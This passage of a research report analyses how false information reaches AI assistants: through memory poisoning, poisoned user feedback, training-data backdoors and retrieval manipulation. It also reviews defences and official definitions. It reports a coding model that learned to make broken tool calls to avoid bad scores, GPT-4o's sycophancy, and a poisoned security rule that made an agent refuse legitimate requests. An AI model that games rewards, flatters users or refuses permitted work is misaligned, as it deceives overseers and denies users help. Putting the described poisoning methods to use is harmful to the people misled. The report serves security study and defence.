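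The planted claim may be true, since a company can be a good source on its subject, but the note still wrongly implies that the user chose to trust it. The request also arrives in the user's own message box, so a defence that treats only documents and web pages as untrusted would miss it.

### Why ordinary filters miss false memories

Several products try to detect prompt injection before the model reads a text. Dash and colleagues tested four of them on memory attacks. PromptArmor did best, catching 67.7 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flagging 1 per cent of harmless texts. It caught 84.4 per cent of the attacks that contained recognisable instructions, but only 42.5 per cent of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. Retraining one of the other detectors on memory attacks raised its detection rate from 38.3 to 47.7 per cent.

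Torres and colleagues found an even larger gap. A detector based on PromptArmor caught 85 per cent of their attacks when the email was worded as an order and 6 per cent when it was worded as a polite statement of fact. These filters look for instructions to the model, and a false statement doesn't contain any. To identify it as false, a filter would need correct information to compare it with, or at least some evidence that the source is unreliable.

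### Checks on what gets written

*The Price of Safety* (2026) sorts memory defences by whether they act before the software stores a note, when it retrieves one, or just before the note affects a decision. The simplest defence at the storage stage is to tell the model to ignore instructions in outside documents to save notes. Of the several wordings Pulipaka and colleagues tried, the strongest reduced storage of false preferences to zero in Claude and Gemini, 1.2 per cent in GPT-5.5 and 6.2 per cent in Kimi. When the researchers rewrote the attack with knowledge of the defence, the rate rose to 64.6 per cent in Kimi and 15.2 per cent in GPT-5.5. The models still saved notes normally when users asked them to.

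Torres and colleagues built a more elaborate defence, AM-Sentry. In its strictest form, a language model scores each proposed note on seven points, such as how trustworthy its source is, whether it contradicts other memories and whether it could change the agent's behavior. A fixed formula combines the scores, and a second model checks whether planted text has manipulated the first model. When the agent retrieves notes, another check drops any that are irrelevant, contain instructions that don't come from a trusted source, or contain unverifiable claims from an untrusted source.

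With the strictest writing policy, three of the models let in an average of 15 per cent of the attacks. The small Llama 3.1 8B, which had trouble following the long checklist, let in 77 per cent. After both checks, fewer than 12 per cent of attacks succeeded with each of the three stronger models, and about 20 per cent with Llama. A comparison filter based only on whether a note would be useful let in 84 per cent, which makes sense because a colleague's new email address looks very useful whether or not it is right.

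The AM-Sentry filter made agents only slightly less useful in the researchers' own test, a simulated working week of emails and meetings. For the A-MEM agent, the score for how closely answers matched the reference answers fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 with most models, and the agent chose the right tool about as often as before. With Llama, however, the filter blocked many legitimate notes. It also requires extra calls to a language model for each note. Torres and colleagues didn't test attackers who knew about AM-Sentry, and Kimi's results suggest that such attackers could do considerably better.

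Asking the user to approve proposed notes would be a more direct check. Users can refuse a note about a preference they don't have, however politely the source worded it. AM-Sentry asks language models for approval instead, so its results don't show how carefully people would read such requests. People who see dozens of requests a day might well accept them all.

### Labels that survive a summary

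If each note were labelled with its source, the software could give a web page less authority than the user. But *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes how an agent may summarise a page in its own words and save the summary, which then looks like the agent's own harmless memory. The paper calls this laundering. A check on the wording finds nothing wrong, and the link to the original page may be gone.

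In one set-up in *Hidden in Memory*, the program that wrote the notes received only the user's question and the assistant's reply, not the attacker's document. With GPT-5.5 as the assistant, the program still stored 75.0 per cent of the false preferences, because the assistant had repeated them. A label based only on that input would have identified the source as the assistant or the user instead of the attacker's document.

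The software therefore has to keep the label outside the text and pass it on to every summary. A label also has little effect unless something acts on it. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) compares labelled summaries alone with a design that also checks, before a risky action, whether the note's source has the authority to support that action. Under such a rule, an unverified web page could inform an answer about a payment but couldn't authorise the payment. The paper also compares a simpler filter, which allows risky notes if their text contains a phrase such as "user-confirmed", but an attacker who controls the text might be able to add that phrase.

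Rules about untrusted information can also be too strict. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* criticises an earlier design for never letting information from untrusted sources lead to an action, even when the information was legitimate. Much of the useful information an assistant learns, such as a changed meeting time or a capital that has moved, comes from sources it can't fully trust.

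### Expiry, inspection and deletion

An expiry date would limit how long a false note lasts, but it would also remove true ones. *MemPoison* leaves this kind of decay to future work, though the results over many sessions suggest that an expiry date would make more difference in Letta, where old entries could stay in every context, than in most of the memory systems, where they already faded. Copies would have to keep the original date, because if each one got a new date, a note that the agent kept acting on might never expire.

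Users of Microsoft's Copilot assistant can already view and remove individual saved memories or turn memory off. Microsoft advises people to look through their memories, delete any they don't recognise, and consider clearing them all after clicking a suspicious link. Checking memories this way works best for short, explicit notes, and it depends on people suspecting a problem. Someone who reads that they prefer a certain supplier may assume they once said so.

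Deleting the suspicious note may not be enough either. In *MemoryDojo*, later copies of the planted content appeared in every memory system, so an agent could keep following an instruction after its user had deleted the original. Provenance records linking each note to the notes it came from would also let the software find the copies and delete them together.

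## Can users' false answers reach the model's weights?

A false note in one person's memory store leaves everyone else's assistant as it was. To change the answers that all users get, a falsehood has to enter the training data for a later version of the model, and the company has to release that version. The usual route from a chat to an update looks like this:

1. The service logs the conversation and any rating the user gave.
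2. The company checks whether the user's settings allow it to train on the conversation.
3. Software strips out unwanted material, such as personal details.
4. The company selects the conversations and ratings it will use.
5. It trains a candidate version on them, together with a great deal of other data.
6. It tests the candidate.
7. It releases the candidate, sometimes to a small group of users first.

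A list of 200 wrong capitals can be left out of the training data, have no noticeable effect on the candidate model, or have an effect that the testers catch.

### What the companies may train on

Companies publish more about when they may train on users' chats than about how they filter or select them. Under Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training*, the company may use chats and coding sessions if the user has agreed, if the conversation is flagged for a safety review, or if the user has submitted it, for instance with the thumbs up and thumbs down buttons. Google says in its May 2026 notice for the Gemini assistant that an activity setting controls whether it uses chats to improve its AI models. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such notices, quotes a passage saying that when the setting is off, future chats won't be used to train Google's models unless the user sends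 feedback.

| Company | Trains on ordinary chats if | Effect of sending feedback |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The user has not opted out | May release the whole conversation, even after an opt-out |
| Anthropic | The user has agreed (safety reviews are an exception) | May release the conversation without that agreement |
| Google | The activity setting is on | May release material even when the setting is off |

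At all three companies, the privacy setting doesn't cover feedback. Feedback also shows the company which replies the user liked, which an ordinary chat doesn't do directly. Someone trying to get a falsehood into training would therefore probably do better by rating replies than by pasting in a list.

Anthropic stores the entire rated conversation for up to five years. If a user deletes a conversation, Anthropic says it will not use it for future training, but the deletion does not change a model already trained on it.

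The filtering these companies describe is mostly for privacy. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data, and Anthropic filters or obscures sensitive data. A false claim that Lyon is the capital of France contains no personal or sensitive data. OpenAI doesn't explain on its help page how it selects conversations or whether anyone checks the answers in them for accuracy.

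### From Tay to GPT-4o

In March 2016, Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and promoted it as getting smarter the more people talked to it. Within a day, users had got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company apologised and blamed a coordinated attack on a weakness that it did not describe. Some of the worst posts came from users telling Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning. It is still unclear how far the conversations changed Tay in any lasting way, though people often cite it as a model that hostile users retrained.

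A better documented case involves ordinary users rather than attackers. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains such an update in two stages. It first fine-tunes the model on good replies written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's replies for correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities. The relative weighting of these signals shapes how the finished model behaves.

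The April update added a signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down ratings from ChatGPT users. Users tend to prefer replies that agree with them, so this signal probably rewarded agreement. The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes and the ratings signal had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

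OpenAI released the model even though some expert testers said it felt slightly off. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it required before release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but that trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs up and thumbs down ratings, the same kind of evidence that had helped cause the problem.

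The release reached everyone on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had realized that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This case shows that ratings from a chat product can help change a model for all its users, but not that they can teach it a particular falsehood. Millions of people mildly prefer being agreed with, so their ratings all pushed in the same direction. Very few would independently reward an assistant for saying that the capital of Australia is Sydney.

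### A new version every five hours

OpenAI described five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, can release a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version, turns users' responses into reward signals and adjusts all the model's weights. It then deploys the new version if tests find no significant regression.

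Cursor trains Composer on how users respond to what the model does, so they don't have to press a rating button. In a comparison test with real users, this training raised the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28 per cent and lowered the share of dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 per cent.

Composer also learned two unintended habits. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It later learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff noticed both habits and changed the scoring.

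Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users complain when their work doesn't get done. That seems right for broken tool calls but less convincing for insecure code, which usually runs, so a user may keep it and in effect reward the model for it. They report no deliberate attack, but they say that the signal is noisy and that it takes large batches of data to show progress, which suggests that a few odd responses from one customer would make little difference.

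### Rewarding a falsehood on purpose

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of whether ratings can teach a model something false. It assumes an attacker with an ordinary account, who can write messages and rate replies but can't write the replies or edit the training data. The model's replies vary, and the attacker approves false ones and disapproves of true ones.

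The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers simulated such an attacker by building datasets of rated replies, mixed these with a public collection of ordinary feedback, and trained the model on the mixture. They mostly used KTO, a preference-tuning method that uses approvals and disapprovals of single replies. They also tried DPO, which uses pairs of replies with one marked as better.

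The researchers first tested how well preference tuning could plant a falsehood if the attacker had full access and wrote the training examples directly. With 200 such examples among 2,000, the model chose the falsehood in 97 per cent of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93 per cent of open answers. Preference tuning can therefore change what a model states as fact as well as its tone.

An attacker who could only rate replies had much less success. The table shows how often the trained model gave the false or insecure answer.

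| Planted content | Method | False examples | Multiple choice | Open answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 51–65% | No clear effect |
| Fake financial news | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 80.7% | No clear effect |
| Fake financial news | KTO | 100, plus 10,000 clean | 73% | Not reported |
| Insecure code | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 53% | 60% |
| Invented facts, preliminary test | KTO | 5,000 of 10,000 | Not reported | 16% |
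| An invented animal | DPO | 200 of 2,000 | 11% | 5% |

Before the attack, the model chose the false claim about the animal 5 per cent of the time and the fake news 34 per cent of the time. The questions had two options, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The rise from 5 to 51 per cent means that the model had stopped rejecting the claim about the animal, but not that it had accepted it. The 65 per cent from a variant of the attack and the results for fake news are better evidence that the model came to favor the falsehood.

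Multiple-choice questions also make it easy for the model to give the false answer, because it is listed among the options. When the researchers asked an open question about what the animal was, the model gave the same answer as before the attack, even when as many as 2,000 of 5,000 training examples were false. With 5,000 false examples out of 10,000, it gave the false answer in 16 per cent of its replies. Chatbot users mostly ask open questions, so these lower figures are closer to what they would notice.

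The exception was insecure code, where the model left out a standard security check in 60 per cent of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favor something it already knows how to do is easier than making it abandon existing knowledge for a new idea. This agrees with evidence that a model's prior affects how easily it takes up a falsehood, whether from its context or from documents that developers write to implant it. Because Sydney is a common mistake, it may resemble the insecure code more than an invented animal does.

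The results for DPO are much weaker than the paper implies. Hillel and colleagues call them "comparable" to those for KTO and conclude that the vulnerability doesn't depend on the training method. They report 11 per cent for DPO, but it is unclear whether that is the final rate or the increase. Either way, it is far below the 51 to 65 per cent under KTO. The vulnerability may exist under both methods, but its size seems to depend heavily on which one a company uses.

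Nobody has tried the attack on a commercial pipeline. Hillel and colleagues confirmed that GPT-5 would produce both true and false replies for an attacker to rate, but they did not train it. In their experiments, the model learned only from ratings. OpenAI says its own training combines ratings with other reward signals, including one that scores whether the answer is correct, so a false reply with a thumbs up might still get a low total score. The paper's claim that one user can change a model for everyone also depends on the company accepting a hundred or more ratings on one subject from the same account.

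### Why the number can matter more than the share

For fake news, the success rate fell only from 80.7 to 73 per cent when the share of false examples fell from 10 per cent (200 in 2,000) to about 1 per cent (100 alongside 10,000 clean ones). We might have expected so much clean data to lower it further.

Hillel and colleagues think that the false examples all push the model in the same direction, while most of the clean ones push it in unrelated directions and so don't cancel them. A simplified sum shows how this could work. Suppose that the log odds of the false answer change by roughly

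p·s − c·s ± r·√n

Here p is the number of false examples, and each pushes the log odds toward the falsehood by s. The c clean examples that directly contradict the falsehood each push back by the same amount. The other n examples are about different things. Each shifts the log odds by a small amount r, up or down at random, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of n.

With invented values of s = 0.05 and r = 0.005, 100 false examples add 5 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by about 150. Ten thousand unrelated examples typically move the log odds by about 0.5, and a million would move them by about 5, with no tendency to favor the truth in either case. But 100 examples that state the correct answer would cancel the false ones. These figures only illustrate the principle, because in real training each further example usually has less effect than the last.

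Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this on a much larger scale. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training data. The documents taught the models a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. The intended behavior was to produce gibberish.

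One hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest model, they made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them.

The pattern was similar in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed to create the backdoor. The results were similar when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

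A company that trains on more data each year therefore can't count on dilution to protect it from backdoors. The experiment taught models to produce gibberish, which isn't a claim about the world, and only when someone typed the trigger. It did not test whether 250 documents could teach a model any false claim, though the finding is often repeated as if it had.

More importantly, a trigger phrase is rare by design, so almost nothing in the clean data contradicts what the model learns about it, and c in the sum above is close to zero. The same is true of the invented animal. But Australia's capital comes up often in ordinary text, and larger collections contain more sentences that name Canberra. If the correct statements increase in proportion to the data, the number of false ones needed to offset them should too, and the share of false statements would matter after all. Nobody appears to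 have repeated the experiment by Souly and colleagues with a well-known fact in place of a trigger.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) also cites a mathematical analysis by Nika and others (2025), which found that an attacker who adds false preference ratings to an existing set may need many of them to mislead the model.

### False comparisons in pre-training

In an earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues did plant false beliefs without a trigger. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of which came from the attacker. The planted text consisted of invented chats in which an assistant always gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison, such as which of two rivers is longer, or always preferred one of two products.

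After that, the researchers gave the models the usual further training to make them helpful and harmless. The models still leaned towards the planted answers more than unpoisoned models did, even on questions worded differently from those in the planted chats. Unlike a backdoor, this bias would affect anyone who asked about the subject.

The test was fairly lenient because it counted a success whenever the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one. A model's answer to a comparison between two rivers is also probably easier to change than its answer naming a famous capital, because training text seldom compares the two rivers directly.

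The amount of planted text was also very large. At 0.1 per cent, it came to about 100 million tokens, over 200 times as much as in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues and more than 30,000 times as much as a list of 200 capitals. Zhang and colleagues tried smaller amounts only for a backdoor that produced gibberish, and that backdoor still worked at 0.001 per cent. We don't know how little text would be enough to plant a false belief.

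The researchers argue that an attacker could control 0.1 per cent of a model's training data. An earlier estimate held that an attacker could alter at least 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia just before one of its regular public copies is made, and Wikipedia made up 4.3 per cent of the training data for the models they used as a template. Multiplying the two gives slightly under 0.3 per cent. However, this would take a large, well-timed campaign of edits that got past Wikipedia's editors and any checks by the developer. The study's own models were also trained on only about 5 per cent as much text as the full version of that template, so the study only approximates commercial training.

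### Does later training remove it?

Developers train models in stages, so a falsehood that gets in early has to survive the later stages. Zhang and colleagues found that a backdoor meant to make models answer harmful requests did not measurably survive safety training, but the false comparisons did. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training.

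In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether clean data at a later stage of training undoes the effect of poisoned data at an earlier one. They used four models of up to 8 billion parameters and a trigger meant to make the model answer harmful requests. Poisoning 2 per cent of the refusal examples in fine-tuning, or about 90 examples, made the trigger work more than 90 per cent of the time. Preference tuning on clean data then reduced that rate almost to zero.

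However, the backdoor had not disappeared, and its effect returned when the attacker also poisoned a small part of the preference data. Under one common method of preference tuning, which first trains a separate reward model, poisoning only the preferences had little effect on the small Qwen model, even when 5 per cent were poisoned. Poisoning only the fine-tuning data also failed, because clean preference tuning removed its effect, but poisoning both succeeded. Under DPO, splitting a fixed number of poisoned examples between fine-tuning and preference tuning worked better than using them all in one stage.

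Sanderson and colleagues call this the "single-attacker illusion", because a company that tests each stage separately could conclude that both are safe. The finding may be relevant to falsehoods that people both publish online and reward in chats, since these could enter training at two points. But in the tests, one attacker used the same rare trigger at both stages. An ordinary false fact has no such trigger to connect its appearances, and later training data is more likely to contain the truth.

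### Models that learn during the conversation

Some experimental systems skip most of this route and update their weights during use. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies a chat system that trains an adapter (a small set of extra weights) on each message the user sends. The training makes the model better at predicting text like the user's. The system discards the adapter when the session ends.

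To separate the effect of the context from the effect of updating the weights, the researchers sent the same series of increasingly harmful messages to two copies of a model, one with updates switched on and one with them off. They did this for 100 harmful goals and counted how often each copy complied with the last request, which neither had trained on.

| Model | Complied, updates off | Complied, updates on |
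|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 31% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% | 23% |

The updates added an average of 13 percentage points after only eleven messages. Most of this increase disappeared when the models answered the same messages but trained on harmless or unrelated text, so it came mainly from what the user had written rather than from the updating itself.

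For the two larger figures in the table, most of the success occurred even with the updates off, so the context contributed more than the weight changes. The experiment also measured compliance with harmful requests rather than false beliefs. Still, a user who pasted 200 wrong capitals into such a system would literally be training it. Other users would be unaffected as long as the company discarded the adapter, but the training could affect them if the company merged adapters from many sessions into a shared model.

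The software around a model can also store bad rules without any change to the weights. One defence for agents writes rules based on past attacks. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026), a single planted attack caused this defence to write a rule that was far too broad. The agent then refused at least one legitimate request in each of ten runs, which did not happen in clean runs. The rule stayed in memory, but it caused fewer refusals as normal use continued.

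### Limits, filters, tests and rollback

If the number of consistent false examples matters more than their share, a company can make an attack harder by limiting how many examples come from one source. If 100 false ratings are enough, as in the fake-news experiment, a limit of five ratings per account on any one claim would force the attacker to use at least 20 accounts. A company could also cap the total number of examples about the same claim, which would help against a coordinated group but would also slow down genuine corrections. Hillel and colleagues call for better protection against malicious feedback, but their experiments don't include such limits.

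Privacy measures can make per-user limits harder to apply. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it, so it would have to apply a per-user limit before that step or use a code that groups one person's ratings without identifying the person.

Filters work well when the unwanted text looks unusual. Feng and colleagues found that a program for screening harmful messages flagged all their attacks before the final request. Another detector, which uses changes in the text's predictability to identify unsafe updates, missed every successful attack on Qwen3-8B. The tests of memory filters showed that plain false statements are harder to catch. Zhang and colleagues expect their false comparisons to get past most filters that developers apply to web text.

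Tests before release have a similar gap. Hillel and colleagues gave their models a short test of general knowledge, and the scores hardly changed after the attack. Testers would learn more by asking the old and new versions the same large set of factual questions and examining the answers that differ, with extra questions on any subject that drew an unusual number of ratings. This can't cover every fact, and it won't reveal a backdoor unless the testers happen to use the trigger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own training data to measure how easily backdoors get into the model and whether later training removes them.

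After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release, even when other measurements look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some new versions earlier and to give more weight to what expert testers notice. These changes should help most with faults that show up in many conversations, because a tester is unlikely to ask about one obscure company or river.

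Rollback also depends on noticing the problem quickly. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o within days because the sycophancy was obvious to many people at once. A planted falsehood on a narrow subject might go unnoticed for months, and by then the last clean version could be several updates old. At Cursor's fastest pace, a week would produce more than 30 new versions. The developer would have to give up all the improvements made since the clean version, or find the false examples and train again without them.

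## Where does prompt injection end and training-time influence begin?

A web page with the 200 wrong capitals can be prompt injection if an assistant finds it in a search, and data poisoning if a later model trains on it. Either way, the user would see the same sentence about Sydney.

A comparison can usually distinguish prompt injection from training-time influence. If an assistant gives the false answer only when web search is on, the answer came from retrieval. Training is the more likely cause if the assistant still gives the answer with search and memory off, but an older version, trained before the page with the false answer existed, does not. News reports about "poisoned" AI seldom include this comparison, so readers have to infer the cause from other clues, such as how quickly the answer changed and whether the assistant cited a page.

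### An invented hot-dog champion

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website called "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs". He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. Within about a day ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI answers in Google Search were repeating his ranking, though Anthropic's Claude did not.

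Germain's test changed the chatbots' answers through retrieval. In his account, published in SoylentNews' *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, he explains that chatbots answer partly from training and partly from web searches, and that he targeted the searches. The speed of the result supports his explanation, because training, testing and releasing a new version of a general assistant normally takes much longer than a day, and two companies would have had to do it at once. Even so, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote about the test under the title *Poisoning AI Training Data*.

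A reader's comment under Schneier's post, dated 25 February, quotes a reply from xAI's assistant Grok calling the article a deliberate fake. By then other people had written about the hoax, so a search could find the correction as easily as the original claim. This is only one reply, quoted by an anonymous reader, but it is consistent with retrieval. A falsehood in the weights would have stayed there until the next update, although a search result might still have led Grok to answer correctly.

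The subject also made the test easy, because hardly anyone else had written about journalists eating hot dogs and no other page contradicted Germain. His page did not need to be popular, since he says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that his website doesn't get much traffic. Claude gave a different answer, but the reason is unclear. Claude might have found the page and rejected it, missed the page, or not searched at all.

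### Groups that try to spoil the data

Unlike Germain, who wanted to expose a weakness, some people publish falsehoods to make AI systems worse. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes r/poison, a Reddit group that started in January and had 46,000 followers by August. It reports that such coordinated groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

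The activists' main target is training. According to TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from*, they hope that future versions of ChatGPT and Gemini will absorb enough bad material to become unreliable. The rabies story isn't evidence that this has worked, because a search summary draws on pages the search engine has just found, which suggests retrieval rather than training. Neither article gives an example of a commercial model whose training the groups have changed.

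False posts could succeed in principle, as the experiments with planted trigger phrases suggest, but a claim that a president died of rabies would have to compete with nearly everything else people write about him. TechRadar also points out that AI companies filter their data. A developer could probably exclude a large public group like r/poison quite easily, but copies of its posts on other sites would be harder to recognise. TechRadar considers specialised systems in hospitals and banks more attractive targets, because developers often train them on narrower data with fewer checks.

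### False phone numbers

In the campaign known as Dark Sourcery, fraudsters try to make money by publishing fake phone numbers, email addresses and login pages for well-known companies in forum posts, reviews, PDF files and fake support pages. When someone asks a chatbot how to reach an airline or a bank, it may find one of these sources and pass on the fraudsters' number.

The security firm Vigilance Security has linked the campaign to 374 brands. TecnoAndroid's *Dark Sourcery, la truffa che inquina i chatbot con falsi contatti* notes that this is the firm's own count and that nobody has established the campaign's real extent. According to Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima*, the researchers found tens of thousands of such pages and called some of the numbers. The people who answered offered help with bookings or bank accounts, and the conversation could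 then turn to card details. The number of victims is unknown.

In these reports, too, the assistants retrieve the false contacts from the web. The clearest evidence comes from The Points Guy's *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (2026), which investigated a similar fraud and traced false numbers to particular pages. In one case, summarised in Travel Noire's *Scammers Are Manipulating Google’s AI Search Results To Target Travelers*, Google's AI Mode recommended a special line for Swiss International Air Lines and cited the hacked website of a fertility clinic. One traveller called a false number that Google displayed and signed a form that led to a $4,500 charge, which her card company stopped. She may have found the number in an ordinary search result rather than an AI answer.

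If retrieval is the cause, removing the page should end the problem. Rutgers University deleted fraudulent files from its website after the investigation, but Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* reports that archived copies of deleted posts still supply AI systems with the false numbers.

It is also unclear who should act. Most of the impersonated companies that replied to the researchers said the matter wasn't theirs to handle, since nobody had broken into their systems. Google said its reward programme for security flaws doesn't cover misleading AI answers. OpenAI closed the report because it could not reproduce the findings, saying that a model's answers vary from one request to the next. That is a weak reason to dismiss a retrieval attack, because a page can mislead many people without appearing in every search.

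### Thirteen words in a Reddit thread

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied research agents, which turn one question into many web searches and write a report with citations. In three open systems, between 17 and 23 per cent of the pages that the agents retrieved came from sites where the public can contribute, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The agents also repeatedly retrieved the same few pages for different questions on the same subject. Someone could therefore influence many reports by adding text to one page, without knowing what any user would ask.

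The researchers used software to intercept the search results and add about 13 words to the short extract from one frequently retrieved page, without posting anything online. The added words promoted something invented, such as a Mexican restaurant near Austin. They ran this on 176 questions in 11 subject groups, including restaurants, antivirus programs and cancelling a subscription.

| System | Altered text reached the agent | Report named the invented thing, if the text reached the agent | Report named it, all runs |
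|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the product of the other two, apart from rounding. The paper's headline figure of 38 to 51 per cent comes from the middle column, so it leaves out the runs in which the search never returned the altered page. Across all runs the rate was 22 to 37 per cent.

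This is the clearest evidence of retrieval among the four cases. The researchers did not train GPT-4o-mini, the model behind the agents, and the invented thing appeared in reports only when the altered text had reached the agent. The false text was only ever in the agents' context and working notes, although the paper calls the agents "poisoned".

Longer pages weakened the effect only slightly. When the agents read up to three whole Reddit threads, each with about 130 added words, the added text made up at most 4 per cent of what they read. They named the invented product or service in 30 to 53 per cent of the runs in which it reached them. The subject made a larger difference. With the short extracts, the agents recommended an invented roadside assistance service in 45 to 100 per cent of such runs, depending on the system, but an invented cryptocurrency investment in no more than 30 per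 cent.

Zhang and colleagues couldn't test commercial agents without publishing falsehoods, so they counted the sources those agents cite. Sites where the public can post supplied 12.1 per cent of the citations in Gemini Deep Research but only 3 of 748 (0.4 per cent) in OpenAI's equivalent. If OpenAI's agent also retrieves few such pages, the attack would rarely reach it, but citations don't show everything an agent has read.

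None of the defences in the study was fully satisfactory. Blocking the public sites stopped the attack and lowered the average quality score of Co-STORM's reports only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but the researchers think the score doesn't measure what readers lose when an agent ignores first-hand experience. Detectors that look for unnatural wording failed because the planted sentences were more fluent than real comments. Comparing a report with an unaffected one on the same question didn't help, since the two were nearly identical apart from one recommendation.

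After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of Reddit groups about medical supplements reported that people were already trying such attacks. The researchers then simulated an attack on 460 questions about supplements, and the agent recommended an invented compound in 10 per cent of its reports. Antipov (2026) reports in *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* that Reddit says it has long fought spam and coordinated campaigns, and may ask the owners of suspicious automated accounts to confirm that a person is behind them.

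### What the official definitions cover

NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), divides attacks on generative models into those at the training stage and those on a deployed model. It also lists four abilities that an attacker might have:

- control of training data, which data poisoning requires
- query access, which allows an attacker to send messages to the model
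- control of resources, such as web pages that the model will read while answering, which indirect prompt injection requires
- control of the model itself, for example through a fine-tuning service

The owner of a false web page may have the first and third of these at once, and which one matters depends on what other people do with the page. NIST's category of data poisoning also covers feedback developers use in training, so a deliberately false rating counts as poisoning if a company trains on it. A memory note would probably count as a resource, since the model reads it while answering.

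OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes lists of common security risks, draws the boundary elsewhere. It renamed its "Training Data Poisoning" category "Data and Model Poisoning", according to HackerOne's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs 2025*. OWASP's *2025 Top 10 Risk & Mitigations for LLMs and Gen AI Apps* (2025) says the category covers data for pre-training, fine-tuning and embedding. Many search systems find relevant passages using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A company folder that contains the wrong capitals could therefore count as poisoned under this definition even if no model ever trains on it.

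According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 list ranks prompt injection first, data and model poisoning fifth, misinformation seventh, and weaknesses in embeddings ninth. The folder could arguably fall under all four. That overlap isn't a serious problem in a list of risks, but it means readers can't tell from the word "poisoning" alone whether anything has happened to the weights. Marketers use the word even more loosely. In Digiday's *WTF is AI poisoning?*, an agency head speaks of hostile content that AI search systems might have "crawled, indexed or retrieved", without distinguishing among the three.

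The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) defines prompt injection by a software design mistake. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C describes developers who combine their own instructions with untrusted text and rely on the model to keep the two apart. In his example, a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV that tells the recruiter's system to approve it. Programmers stopped a similar attack, called SQL injection, because a database can separate commands from data completely. A language model has no such separation, so David C doubts that anyone will ever rule out prompt injection in the same way. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" because a stranger's text can misdirect its powers.

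His definition concerns text that a model treats as an instruction. Germain's article contained no instructions, and most of the false phone numbers, as the reports describe them, came with none. These cases are prompt injection only in the looser sense that includes false information and patterns to follow. David C's post doesn't discuss training, so it can't be used to decide where injection ends. People have proposed at least three tests for deciding that.

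### Did the weights change?

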